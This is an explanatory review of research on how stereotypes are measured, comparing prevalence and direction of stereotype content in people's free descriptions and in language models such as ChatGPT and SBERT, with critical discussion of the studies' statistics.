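Jeoung and colleagues measured the exaggeration by dividing the error for Republicans by the true gap between the parties. GPT-4's score on health insurance is (6.0 − 4.9) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.61. A score of 0 is accurate, and a score of 1 is an overshoot as large as the gap. Averaged over the ten issues, people scored 0.44 and the models scored between 0.59 (Llama 3 8B) and 1.66 (GPT-3.5 and Gemini). Scores varied a lot between issues, partly because the measure becomes unstable when the true gap is small. On women's rights, where supporters of the two parties were only 0.27 points apart, people scored 3.26 and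 GPT-4 scored 0.05.

The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty and fairness, and compared the results with the answers of 716 party supporters. Five of the six models exaggerated less on this questionnaire, and Llama 3 8B erred in the opposite direction. The researchers had no human guesses about the parties to compare with the models' answers.

The models may exaggerate less than their results on the election survey suggest. The survey file covers 1948 to 2020, so if the parties moved apart over that period, a model that placed today's parties correctly would look too extreme. The question also asks about parties, and a model might reasonably answer for politicians rather than voters. That wording can't explain why models exaggerated more than people did, since people answered the same question.

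It is harder to establish whether diagnosticity causes the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues fitted a second score, which expresses a model's error as a multiple of how diagnostic the most typically Republican answers are. The score was positive in most cases, which they take as a sign of the heuristic. But the score for Republicans is defined so that it is positive whenever a model places them too far towards the Republican end, whatever the reason, so it adds little to the first score.

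Comparing two issues gives stronger evidence. On the liberal-to-conservative scale, the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats is 6, which is also the answer Republicans give most often. On defence spending, the most distinctive answer is again 6, but the most common is 4. If models overweight distinctive answers, they should overshoot more on defence, and all four models in this comparison did. GPT-3.5, for instance, was 2.01 points too high on defence and 0.89 on the liberal-to-conservative scale. Bordalo and colleagues' theory predicts this result, though two issues are very few.

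### Prompts meant to reduce the exaggeration

People can sometimes correct a biased judgement once they know about the bias. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts based on this idea. One explained the heuristic before asking the question. Another asked the model to give reasons. The third showed the model its original answer with the explanation and told it to revise the answer.

The measure used to judge the prompts takes the answer that most distinguishes Republicans in a model's output, and divides how diagnostic it is there by the share of real Republicans who give it. Higher values suggest more stereotyping. On the survey questions, GPT-4's value fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt, compared with 18 for the voters' own answers. The values for GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 also fell with every prompt. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B started below the voters' figure. Qwen2.5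 barely changed on these questions, and explaining the heuristic to Llama 3 8B raised its value from 11 to 17.

The large drops may not reflect better answers. Jeoung and colleagues added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the measure depend on the number of runs. If a model gives an answer for Republicans in all 20 runs and never for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1. With five runs, it would be 6 to 1. On four of the ten issues, GPT-4's value fell by a factor of 3.5, which is 21 ÷ 6, both when the prompt explained the heuristic and when it asked for reasons. The same drop would appear if GPT-4's answers had stayed equally one-sided and the researchers had run the new prompts only five times. They report 20 runs, so this explanation is only inferred from the arithmetic, but it makes the benefit of the prompts uncertain.

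A prevalence measure could not have detected the exaggeration. If 15 of a model's 50 words about Republicans concern Beliefs, the prevalence is 0.3 whether those words are mild or extreme, and whether or not they are true of most Republicans. Jeoung and colleagues chose the issues in advance, so their method could not detect how often a model raises each issue unprompted, which a prevalence measure would. A model could place both parties perfectly on all ten issues and still, when asked to describe them freely, write mostly about religion for Republicans and mostly about race for Democrats.

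### The measures compared

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How much of the description of nurses is about Warmth? | Free descriptions, coded by dimension |
| Resemblance | How well does this person fit the picture of a nurse? | Ratings of similarity or typicality |
| Diagnosticity | How much more common is kindness among nurses than among doctors? | Frequencies in both groups |
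| Diagnostic ratio | How much more common do people think kindness is among nurses than in general? | Two percentage estimates |
| Consensus | How many people call nurses kind? | Answers from many people |
| Believed share | What percentage of nurses do people think are kind? | One percentage estimate |
| True share | What percentage of nurses are kind? | Data on nurses themselves |
| Extremity | How kind are nurses supposed to be? | Rating scales or word intensities |
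| Accessibility | How soon does kindness come to mind? | Order of answers or response times |
| Perceived variability | How much do people think nurses differ in kindness? | Estimates of the spread within the group |

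## What people say when they describe groups freely

Nicolas and colleagues introduced prevalence in 2022 as part of their spontaneous stereotype content model. The model describes stereotypes and doesn't try to explain where they come from. It lists the dimensions that come up when people describe groups in their own words, along with how often and how soon each one comes up and how favourable the words are. The evidence comes from four studies with 1,470 participants in total.

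### The subjects people bring up

The first study covered 43 groups, including vegans, chief executives, drug addicts and Christians, and people wrote six answers per group. In the second, 250 people each saw 30 groups from the full set of 87, typed one answer per group as fast as they could, and then repeated the task with the same groups. In the third, 402 people wrote three answers for each of six groups and then sorted their own answers into dimensions. The table compares their sorting with the dictionary coding of the first two studies.

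| Dimension | Six answers per group, dictionary | One quick answer, dictionary | Three answers, participants' own coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 18.5% | 15.3% | 8% |
| Sociability | 16.2% | 11.6% | 15% |
| Ability | 15.7% | 18% | 20% |
| Assertiveness | 14.1% | 13.1% | 11% |
| Emotion | 9.3% | 6.4% | not an option |
| Status | 9% | 11.3% | 11% |
| Appearance | 7% | 6.8% | not an option |
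| Health | 4.8% | 3.7% | not an option |
| Beliefs | 4.2% | 7% | 12% |
| Deviance | 3.1% | 3.9% | not an option |
| Occupation | 3% | 3.5% | not an option |
| Social groups | 1.6% | 2.7% | not an option |
| Geography | 1.2% | 1.5% | not an option |
| No match | 13.5% | 15% | 23% |

With dictionary coding, the four facets of Warmth and Competence were the most common dimensions in both studies, so the stereotype content model is correct that they are important. But the seven dimensions that participants could not choose in the third study make up 30% of the answers in the first study (somewhat less if words on two lists are counted only once). Neither the stereotype content model nor the agency-beliefs-communion model covers any of these seven.

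The answers were close to neutral overall, with an average valence of −0.04 in the first study and −0.02 in the speeded one. Words about Ability were favourable on average (0.14 and 0.11), while words about Morality were unfavourable (−0.09 and −0.17). Nicolas and colleagues connect this to earlier findings on how people judge individuals. People seem to think of decent behaviour as normal, so they infer more about someone from dishonesty than from honesty, but they infer more from skill than from a lack of it.

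The dictionaries gave Morality a direction of −0.21 in the first study and −0.27 in the second. When participants coded their own words, the direction was −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but still the lowest of the six available dimensions. The dictionaries may exaggerate the negativity because their Morality list consists mostly of words for low morality.

In participants' own coding, Morality also fell from first place to last. Nicolas and colleagues reply that choosing from a fixed set of options changes how people respond, and that the dictionaries had placed over 36% of the "no match" answers in dimensions such as Appearance, which participants could not choose. This explains the "no match" answers better than the fall in Morality, which was an option. The limit of one category per word may have mattered more. Someone who had called rich people "greedy" might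 have had to choose between "untrustworthy/immoral" and "wealthy/high-status", whereas the dictionaries can count a word under both.

The method affects whether people seem to talk more about Warmth or Competence. Nicolas and colleagues took the first study as support for Warmth being the dimension people use most. The facets add up to about 35% for Warmth and 30% for Competence in that study, but 27% and 31% in the speeded study and 23% and 31% in participants' own coding. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, though they could still be misleading if the words that the dictionaries misclassify are more common for some groups than for others.

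### Similar ratings, different descriptions

The participants in the third study also rated each group from 1 to 5 on Warmth, Competence, Status and Beliefs. The contrast between nurses and doctors comes from this study, as do others like it. People rated farmers and Christians as similarly warm and competent, but wrote more about Competence for farmers and more about Warmth for Christians. Black people and Asian people both received middling ratings on Warmth and Competence, but Warmth took up more of the descriptions of Black people, and Competence more of the descriptions of Asian people.

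The last contrast is harder to interpret than the one between nurses and doctors. Since people rate nurses as very warm, most of the Warmth words they use for nurses are probably compliments. When a group's warmth rating is middling, a high prevalence of Warmth could come from compliments, insults or both.

Obese people and poor people were among the lowest-rated groups on Warmth and Competence, but participants brought up these dimensions less for them than for other groups, and wrote more about subjects such as Appearance, Health and Emotion. A researcher who had used only rating scales would miss this and conclude that Americans see them as cold and incompetent. The stereotype content model emphasises how cold homeless people supposedly are, but participants were much more likely to describe them with Emotion words such as "sad" and "desperate". Politicians got average to high ratings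 for Competence, but participants wrote mostly about their lack of Warmth.

These examples rest on little data per group. Each of the 402 people described six of the 87 groups, so about 28 people described each group, and together they wrote about 83 words about it. The 87 groups also form 3,741 possible pairs, so a few pairs would match on ratings and differ in prevalence by chance. The result for nurses and doctors is easy to believe because it fits what most people would expect, but the less familiar pairs deserve more caution.

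### How prevalence changes the effect of direction

Nicolas and colleagues expected prevalence to matter for how people see a group overall. Nicolas and Caliskan, who later applied the measure to language models, explain the reasoning by describing memory as a network in which a category has stronger links to some characteristics than to others. A dimension that comes up often presumably has a strong link to the group, so being high or low on it should count for more in people's overall view.

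This is a prediction about an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. For example, fertiliser may help a plant a lot if the plant gets enough water and hardly at all if it doesn't. For a single dimension, the statistical model looks like this:

**general valence = a + b × direction + c × prevalence + d × (direction × prevalence)**

The effect of direction is then b + d × prevalence. If d is zero, being seen as competent goes with the same improvement in general valence whether or not people mention Competence. If d is positive, the improvement is larger when they mention it.

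Nicolas and colleagues measured direction and general valence with rating scales, and prevalence with dictionary coding.

| Dimension | Effect of direction when no answers concern the dimension | Effect when all three answers do | Interaction (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.03 | .044 |
| Competence | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.04 | .004 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores typically vary. When someone rates a group one standard deviation above average for Competence, their rating of the group's general valence tends to be 0.18 standard deviations higher if none of their three words concern Competence, and 0.32 higher if all three do.

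Both interactions were as predicted but small. One more standard deviation of prevalence raised the effect of direction by only 0.03 or 0.04. Direction also mattered a good deal when prevalence was zero. The effect of Warmth among people who never mentioned it was about four fifths of its effect among people who wrote about nothing else. The proportion for Competence was a little over half, so prevalence mattered more for Competence.

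The Warmth result is also statistically weak. If there were no real interaction, one at least this large would still turn up by chance about 4% of the time (the p-value), just under the usual 5% limit. The result would miss the stricter 2.5% limit commonly used when running two tests. However, Nicolas and colleagues report largely similar patterns in the data from their first study and in a repeat of the third.

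There are other possible explanations for the interaction. People who write three words about a group's Competence may have clearer ideas about it, and so give more consistent ratings. Consistent ratings correlate more strongly with other measures, which would produce the same pattern even if prevalence had no influence on anyone's opinion. Nicolas and colleagues also describe the result in terms of people's own attitudes, saying, for instance, that people who see Democrats as warm, and think of them mainly in those terms, feel more positively about them. But the questions were about how society sees each group, and participants may not share those views.

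A characteristic strongly linked to a group in memory should come to mind both often (prevalence) and early (accessibility), but the two measures sometimes disagree. Participants wrote more about Warmth but tended to mention Competence sooner when describing White people and Catholics, and the reverse was true for Hispanic people and atheists. Nicolas and colleagues conclude that prevalence and accessibility are separate properties, each related to the strength of the link in a different way.

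Nicolas and colleagues also tested how much participants' answers add to ratings in predicting general valence. Ratings of Warmth, Competence, Status and Beliefs explained 47.5% of the variation, and adding embeddings of the answers raised this to 54.5%. The gain is larger than the typical effect in social psychology, but it does not measure what prevalence adds. An embedding captures almost everything about a word, including how favourable it is, so some of the gain may come from people using nicer words for groups they think society likes.

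### Deciding which groups to prioritise

The fourth study tested whether the less familiar dimensions predict decisions. Each of 418 people saw three of 72 groups. They imagined being in charge of various programmes and rated how much priority each group should get, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). They then wrote four answers about each group and rated it on 13 traits, such as "healthy", "sad" and "American".

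The table gives the effects of prevalence and direction when both are in the same model. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| Decision | Dimension | Prevalence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early COVID-19 vaccination | Health | 0.051* | 0.018 |
| Psychological counselling | Emotion | 0.053* | 0.058* |
| Programmes to make people feel included | Deviance | −0.022 | 0.197* |
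| Protection from unfair immigration stops | Geography | 0.054* | −0.060* |
| Protection from bias in face recognition | Appearance | −0.048 | 0.181* |
| Protection from bias in online hiring | Social groups | −0.043* | not measured |

For vaccination, only prevalence mattered. People gave higher priority to groups they described in terms of Health, but their ratings of how healthy the groups were made no detectable difference. Only direction mattered for inclusion programmes, where groups rated as more unusual got higher priority. Both measures predicted decisions about counselling and immigration. Groups that people rated as less American, and described more in terms of where they come from, got more protection from immigration stops. Controlling for Warmth and Competence didn't change which of these results were significant.

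Prevalence and direction are hard to separate for Health, which complicates the vaccination result, in what looks like the clearest case for measuring prevalence. In the first study, words about Health had the lowest average valence of any dimension (−0.22), and the Health dictionary consists almost entirely of words for illness. A high prevalence of Health therefore mostly means that people described the group as ill. Prevalence may have predicted vaccination priority better than the rating did because it measured perceived illness better, not because talking about Health matters regardless of what people say.

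Another problem is that participants made their decisions before they wrote their descriptions, so someone who had just put elderly people first for a vaccine might well have had illness in mind when describing them. The descriptions in this study were less spontaneous than those in the other studies.

The effects of prevalence are tiny, around 0.05 standard deviations, compared with nearly 0.2 for direction in two of the decisions. The researchers tested more than one rating for some dimensions, and not all of them predicted the decisions. "Sad" predicted priority for counselling, for example, but "angry" did not. For hiring, they had expected Appearance to matter, but the result they highlight is for Social groups. Most of the effects appeared again when they repeated the study. The fourth study makes a good case for looking beyond Warmth and Competence, but a weaker one for measuring prevalence.

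### Later studies in other countries

Nicolas and colleagues recruited the four samples through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Participants were mostly White, with an average age in the mid-thirties. A supplementary study in Spain and Colombia reproduced most of the patterns. One exception was that words about Ability became rarer towards the end of people's lists in the United States but not in the supplementary study.

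Other researchers have since used free listing and the same dictionaries to study particular groups. Sanrey and Yzerbyt (2026), in *As warm as competent, really?*, studied stereotypes of autistic people in France, with 497 psychology students and 667 members of the public. Participants listed up to five characteristics that people in general associate with autistic people. They also rated, from 1 to 9, how much people attribute each of 12 traits to autistic people.

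| Facet | Average rating, students | Average rating, public | Share of words, students | Share of words, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 3.90 | 2.76 | 26.4% | 31.6% |
| Morality | 6.35 | 6.72 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Ability | 5.08 | 5.26 | 27.9% | 20.1% |
| Assertiveness | 4.76 | 4.78 | 8.0% | 6.4% |

Morality had the highest ratings of the four facets and by far the lowest prevalence in both samples. This contrast is sharper than the one between nurses and doctors, and is based on many more people per group. Anyone who saw only the ratings would think moral goodness was central to the French stereotype of autistic people, but hardly anyone mentioned it.

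The few Morality words people wrote were mostly unfavourable, and many were about violence. Sanrey and Yzerbyt suggest that a rating scale leads people to draw on knowledge that isn't central to their stereotype, such as the idea that autistic people can't lie. But the two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Morality ratings were for "moral", "sincere" and "honest", and a person can believe that someone is honest and also potentially violent. The estimates of how favourable the words were are also imprecise, because the students wrote only 62 Morality words and the public only 91.

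*Spontaneous Stereotypes About Individuals With Mental Illnesses* (2026) reports two studies in which stereotypes of various mental illnesses were all generally negative but differed greatly in which facets were important. According to Sanrey and Yzerbyt, people describe those with phobias mainly in terms of Assertiveness, and those with schizophrenia in terms of Morality and Sociability. A measure of general valence would show that people view both groups unfavourably, but not that they see one as timid and the other as dangerous or withdrawn.

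An Italian study shows how much a prevalence figure can depend on how a single word is coded. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) asked 245 young Italians for the words people commonly use to describe Southern Italians, and analysed 821 words from the 204 who gave at least two. Sociability accounted for 30.2% of the words, Morality for 25.3%, Ability for 22.6% and Assertiveness for 13%. The words broadly matched participants' ratings, which were high for Sociability and low for the other three facets. As in the American studies, what people wrote first differed from what they wrote most often. Sociability was the most common subject overall, but the first word was more often about low Ability (86 people) than about high Sociability (54).

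Caldera and Mosso translated the answers into English and hand-coded words that were missing from the dictionaries. The most frequent word was "terrone", a slur for Southern Italians, which appeared 92 times. They coded it as low Ability because it implies ignorance, and it makes up about half of the Ability words. If they had coded it as a word about where people come from, the prevalence of Ability would have fallen from 22.6% to about 11%, and low Ability might no longer have been the most common first answer. Slurs are generally hard to code with dictionaries because they express contempt for a group without necessarily attributing any one trait to it.

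The French and Italian studies of autism support the claim that ratings and free descriptions can give different pictures of a group, but neither tested whether prevalence changes the effect of direction.

Some researchers who use free listing compare individual traits instead of grouping them into dimensions. *Intersectional stereotypes* (Gans, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2026) analysed the traits that 426 Americans listed for women of different ages and races. Research assistants merged synonyms such as "beautiful" and "attractive" by hand, and the researchers then compared the lists for each group. Old White women shared more traits with old women in general than with White women, which Gans and colleagues attribute to age being more distinctive than Whiteness in the United States. A comparison by dimension could have missed this, because two groups can have the same prevalence of Appearance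 when people call one "beautiful" and the other "wrinkled". Comparing individual traits keeps that difference, but it takes much more work by hand and doesn't show how much of a description concerns a whole subject, such as appearance.

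## Groups that models rate alike but describe differently

Nicolas and Caliskan were the first to test whether language models, like people, can describe two groups equally favourably on a dimension but use that dimension far more often to describe one of them. Their study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in November 2024, covered SBERT and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so the study is a better guide to how direction and prevalence work as measures than to what a current chatbot writes about any particular group.

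### How the researchers collected the words

The researchers and three assistants gathered synonyms for each of the 87 categories, for a total of 1,366 terms, about 16 per category. ChatGPT and SBERT each supplied 50 words per term, and the researchers used the dictionaries to code these words for Warmth and Competence. ChatGPT's results cover 86 categories because they exclude "Black".

The researchers set ChatGPT to its most predictable mode, in which it gives practically the same answer every time, and collected one list per term. The margins of error therefore reflect differences between terms for the same category, not between repeated runs. The terms include singular and plural forms, so if the lists for "nurse" and "nurses" are nearly identical, counting them as two observations makes the results look more certain than they are.

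The researchers also ran the procedure on surnames associated with Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. Names are the more traditional way to test a language model for racial bias because they indicate a group without mentioning it.

The human comparison sample was 1,790 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and race. Each participant wrote four characteristics for each of three terms and rated how favourably society views the people each term refers to. About 11 participants described each term.

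### Pairs of groups

The table gives the pairs for which Nicolas and Caliskan report figures, all from ChatGPT. The group with the higher prevalence comes first. The differences are in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Pair | Dimension | Difference in direction | p-value | Difference in prevalence | p-value |
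|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians and Hindus | Warmth | 0.08 | .915 | 3.38 | .001 |
| Engineers and musicians | Competence | 0.07 | .875 | 1.36 | .006 |
| White-collar and blue-collar workers | Competence | 0.65 | .265 | 3.57 | <.001 |
| Welfare recipients and unemployed people | Warmth | 0.96 | .197 | 3.55 | <.001 |
| Women and men | Warmth | 1.00 | .056 | 1.40 | .010 |

Christians and Hindus are the clearest example. ChatGPT used about equally favourable Warmth words for both groups, but it used far more of them for Christians. Engineers and musicians show the same pattern for Competence, with a smaller gap in prevalence. The researchers also name several pairs without giving figures, including geeks and goths for Competence, sex workers and homeless people for Warmth, and Asian and Middle Eastern people for both.

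The last two pairs in the table are weaker examples. None of the differences in direction is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the directions are the same. The difference of 1.00 between women and men is large by the usual convention, and its p-value of .056 is just above the 5% limit. With more terms for each sex, the same difference would have been significant, and the pair would have differed in both respects.

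A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the difference between women and men of about 0 to 2.0 in direction and 0.3 to 2.5 in prevalence. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so there is no good evidence that the sexes differ more in prevalence than in direction. For welfare recipients and unemployed people, the range for direction is about −0.5 to 2.4. Their gap in prevalence is probably larger than their gap in direction, but ChatGPT may well have described one group's Warmth much less favourably than the other's.

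Even for Christians and Hindus, the range for direction is about −1.4 to 1.5. To show that two groups have the same direction, a researcher would need an equivalence test, setting in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible and checking that the whole range falls within that limit. None of the five pairs would pass with a limit of 0.5. Nicolas and Caliskan advise caution about statistical significance in these comparisons and ask readers to look at the sizes of the differences instead.

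The effect sizes are also hard to compare. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the spread of the scores, so a wider spread makes d smaller. Direction scores may have a wider spread because they are based on fewer words than prevalence scores. Some of the contrast between the two columns could therefore come from using Cohen's d, and the raw word counts for each pair would be easier to interpret.

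As in the human study, the examples come from thousands of possible pairs, in this case 3,655. About 180 of these would have a p-value below .05 by chance alone, which makes the results for engineers and musicians (p = .006) and for women and men (p = .010) less impressive. The pairs help illustrate that direction and prevalence are separate, but the evidence for this has to come from all the categories together.

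### Surnames

The surname results include the scores themselves, which makes them easier to judge.

| Model | Surnames | Warmth direction | Warmth prevalence | Competence direction | Competence prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Asian | 0.639 | 0.21 | 0.776 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT | Hispanic | 0.828 | 0.36 | 0.928 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT | White | 0.947 | 0.41 | 0.884 | 0.43 |
| SBERT | Asian | −0.295 | 0.118 | 0.522 | 0.040 |
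| SBERT | Hispanic | −0.494 | 0.081 | 0.442 | 0.027 |
| SBERT | White | −0.536 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.066 |

ChatGPT's Competence scores for Hispanic and White surnames are the best example in the study. Nearly all the Competence words were favourable for both groups, and direction was slightly higher for the Hispanic names. But Competence words made up 31% of the words for Hispanic names, compared with 43% for White names. An auditor who looked only at direction would find no bias against people with Hispanic names, and perhaps a slight bias in their favour. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that other subjects, such as foreignness, may have replaced Competence in the Hispanic lists.

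They report the same contrast for SBERT, where it is much less convincing. A Competence prevalence of 0.027 is between one and two words out of 50, and 0.066 is about three. The direction scores are far apart, at 0.442 and 0.064. That difference isn't significant, but with so few words even a large difference would be hard to detect. SBERT's Warmth scores fit the pattern better. Direction is similar for Hispanic and White surnames, at about −0.5, while prevalence is 0.081 for the Hispanic names and 0.147 for the White ones.

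An audit of direction alone would still find some biases. For example, ChatGPT used fewer Warmth words for Asian surnames than for Hispanic or White ones, and the words it did use were less favourable.

The researchers found that biases in the surname results did not necessarily appear with the category terms, or vice versa. They suggest this may be because a term such as "rich", unlike a surname, brings in words that merely define it, like "wealthy". A surname may also carry associations unrelated to ethnicity, such as a famous person who shares it. The researchers recommend that auditors test both surnames and category terms.

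### How much the two measures overlap

If direction and prevalence were two versions of the same measure, one would predict the other. Nicolas and Caliskan tested this by calculating how much of the variation in prevalence direction explains. They also included the square of direction, because without it they could miss a U-shaped relationship, in which groups with extreme scores at either end tend to have high prevalence.

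| | ChatGPT, Warmth | ChatGPT, Competence | SBERT, Warmth | SBERT, Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category terms | 5.1% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Surnames | 36.6% | 26.5% | 4.5% | 12.1% |

For category terms, direction explains only 3% to 6% of the variation in prevalence, so how favourably a model describes a group's Warmth is a very poor predictor of how much of the description concerns Warmth. This is the main evidence that the measures are separate, and it draws on all the categories rather than a few chosen pairs.

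Direction and prevalence overlap much more for surnames in ChatGPT. For Warmth, this is probably because the Asian names score low on both measures, and any set of names that scores low on both makes one measure a better predictor of the other. How well direction can substitute for prevalence may therefore depend on which groups an auditor compares.

### Predicting how favourably a group is seen

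The researchers next tested whether prevalence helps predict general valence. For each model, they started with direction on Warmth and Competence, then added the prevalence of each, and finally the interaction between direction and prevalence, as in the earlier study of people. The table shows how much of the variation in general valence each step explains.

| Words from | General valence rated by | Direction only | Plus prevalence | Plus interaction |
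|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 14.1% | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| SBERT | SBERT | 11.3% | 16.1% | 33.7% |
| ChatGPT | People | 17.1% | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| SBERT | People | 2.7% | 13.0% | 16.7% |

Each addition improved the prediction more than extra variables would by chance. The human ratings are the more demanding test, because ChatGPT's word lists and ratings could share the model's quirks. With ChatGPT's words, the improvement was nearly as large for the human ratings as for ChatGPT's own, although only the interaction for Warmth was significant for the human ratings.

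In the second step, a higher prevalence of Competence went with a higher rating, and a higher prevalence of Warmth with a lower one. Ten extra Competence words in a list of 50 raised ChatGPT's predicted rating by 0.13 points on a 1-to-5 scale, while ten extra Warmth words lowered it by 0.08. The Warmth result seems odd, but Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that it arises because Warmth stereotypes are more negative than those about Competence and other subjects.

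That is true of people's descriptions but doesn't fit ChatGPT's. In the data from Nicolas and Caliskan's taxonomy study, ChatGPT's words had an average valence of 0.19, and words about Morality (0.27) and Sociability (0.22) were a little more favourable.

The third step gives a better explanation, because it lets the effect of extra Warmth words depend on what the words are. Its coefficients imply the following for ChatGPT's own ratings:

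**effect of Warmth prevalence = −0.448 + 1.700 × Warmth direction**

Suppose a category's share of Warmth words rises from 5 in 50 to 25 in 50. If most of the words are unfavourable, with a direction of −0.5, the predicted rating falls by 0.52 points. If most are favourable, with a direction of 0.8, it rises by 0.36. The predicted rating doesn't change at a direction of about 0.26, which is close to the average for Warmth in ChatGPT's lists. So more Warmth words lower the rating of groups whose Warmth ChatGPT describes badly, such as welfare recipients, and raise the rating of groups whose Warmth it describes well.

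The effect of direction also depends on prevalence. When the prevalence of Competence was one standard deviation below average (about 8 words out of 50), moving from a direction of 0 to 1 raised ChatGPT's rating by 0.064 points, which was not significant. When it was one standard deviation above average (about 31 words), the same move raised the rating by 0.345 points. These word counts are worked back from the coefficients.

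### What the interaction adds

Nicolas and Caliskan interpret the interaction, like the earlier one in people, as a sign that direction counts for more when a category is strongly associated with the dimension. There is a simpler explanation, which follows from how they calculated the scores. When direction and prevalence come from the same list of words, multiplying them cancels the number of words on the dimension:

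**direction × prevalence = (high words − low words) ÷ all words**

The interaction is therefore the surplus of high words over low words, as a share of the whole list. For example, a 50-word list has a surplus of 6 words, or 0.12, whether it contains 10 Warmth words (8 high, 2 low) or 30 (18 high, 12 low). If ChatGPT's rating of a group depended only on how many high and low words it listed for that group, the interaction would predict the rating well, whatever the strength of any association.

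The figures for Competence fit this explanation. If every high word added the same amount to the rating and every low word subtracted the same amount, the effect of direction would be proportional to the number of Competence words. The effect with 8 words should then be about a quarter of the effect with 31, and the observed effect was just under a fifth. With the interaction in the model, the separate effects of Warmth and Competence direction on ChatGPT's own ratings were no longer significant.

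An auditor who averages the valence of every word in the list already has something close to this surplus. The three-step test compares prevalence only with direction, so it doesn't show that prevalence improves on a measure of the words' overall valence.

Nicolas and Caliskan made that comparison in an exploratory analysis for the taxonomy study. The average valence of ChatGPT's words explained 55.3% of the variation in people's ratings of the groups, and adding the prevalence of every dimension raised this to 62.0%. Prevalence may therefore add some information about general valence beyond the average, but the gain is modest, and adding more than a dozen variables automatically produces part of it.

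The results for the pairs and surnames don't depend on the interaction. If a model describes people with Hispanic names less in terms of Competence, it is describing them differently, whether or not this affects how favourably the model or anyone else rates them.

### Whether noise could explain the results

Noise can also make two measures look less related than they are. Direction scores are noisy when they are based on a few words, so the low overlap of 3% to 6% might hide a stronger relationship. Nicolas and Caliskan don't test for this directly, but their comparison with people is a good check.

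The table shows that ChatGPT's direction scores predict people's direction scores better than they predict people's prevalence scores. They would predict both about equally well if direction and prevalence were the same thing measured with noise.

| ChatGPT's score | Correlation with people's direction score on that dimension | Correlation with people's prevalence score on that dimension |
|---|---|---|
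| Warmth direction | 0.352 | −0.045 |
| Warmth prevalence | 0.041 | 0.442 |
| Competence direction | 0.501 | 0.173 |
| Competence prevalence | 0.195 | 0.503 |

Each of ChatGPT's scores is clearly related to the matching human score and only weakly, if at all, to the other one. Noise would have lowered all of these correlations, not only the weak ones. After a standard correction for noise, the estimated overlap between direction and prevalence is about 13% for Competence and close to zero for Warmth. The correction is rough, and shared coding errors may have raised the matching correlations, because the researchers coded the human and model words with the same dictionaries. Still, the overlap would have to be several times larger before an auditor could use direction in place of prevalence.

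To check that ChatGPT's scores don't correlate with just any measure, the researchers also compared them with how often people mentioned body parts and wrote fillers such as "uh" and "um". None of the correlations was significant.

SBERT does much worse on the same check. Its Warmth direction correlates with people's Warmth direction at only 0.118, while its Warmth prevalence correlates at −0.282. The number of Warmth words near a group's name in SBERT therefore predicts how coldly people describe the group better than SBERT's Warmth direction does. One possible reason is that the Morality dictionary contains about four times as many low words as high ones, so a group with many matches tends to have many unfavourable ones. This would also explain why adding prevalence improved SBERT's prediction of the human ratings so much, from 2.7% to 13.0%. Warmth prevalence in SBERT seems to partly measure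 unfavourable content, so it is poor evidence that prevalence is a separate property.

Noise is a bigger problem for the interaction than for the overlap. Direction is noisiest where prevalence is low, and noisier measures predict other things less well. Direction would therefore appear to matter less for groups with few words on a dimension, even if it mattered equally for all groups.

A rough calculation suggests that noise explains only part of the drop. By the earlier approximation, the sampling error of direction is about 0.28 with 8 words and 0.14 with 31. If the true direction scores of different terms have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is a guess, noise alone would reduce the effect of direction with 8 words to about three quarters of its effect with 31. The observed effect with 8 words is less than a fifth of the effect with 31, which is closer to the quarter expected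 from counting favourable and unfavourable words.

The earlier test in people avoids most of these problems because Nicolas and colleagues measured direction with rating scales. A participant who wrote nothing about Competence still rated the group's competence, so the rating didn't get noisier as prevalence fell. Also, multiplying a rating by a share of words doesn't produce a count of favourable words. The interaction in that test was very small. They also remark that rating scales tend to show larger effects than direction scores from the dictionaries, as one would expect if the dictionary scores are noisier.

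The difference between the two studies is what one would expect if much of the interaction in language models comes from how the researchers scored the words. It isn't proof, because the studies also analysed different data: individual people's answers in one and single lists produced by a model in the other. For a fairer comparison, an auditor could ask the model to rate each group's warmth and competence from 1 to 5, and use those ratings instead of the dictionary scores for direction. The auditor could also split each list into odd- and even-numbered words and check whether the two halves get similar scores.

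### Differences between the two models

Nicolas and Caliskan found pairs of groups with similar direction but different prevalence in both models, though often not the same pairs. Among surnames, for example, Warmth was more prevalent for Hispanic names (0.36) than for Asian names (0.21) in ChatGPT, but slightly more prevalent for Asian names (0.118) than for Hispanic names (0.081) in SBERT. The SBERT difference is not significant, so the models may differ only in whether they show a gap.

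The researchers take the pattern shared across models as a sign that their conclusion is robust. That is reasonable for the general claim that direction and prevalence can vary separately, though SBERT's weaker scores make the agreement less of an independent confirmation than it first appears. The shared pattern doesn't help an auditor identify which groups a particular model treats differently, because an answer for one model may be wrong for another.

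It is also unclear whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods. The ChatGPT words came from a safety-trained model's response to a question, whereas the SBERT words came directly from that model's embeddings. Nicolas and Caliskan mention differences in training data and method as possible causes and leave the question to later research.

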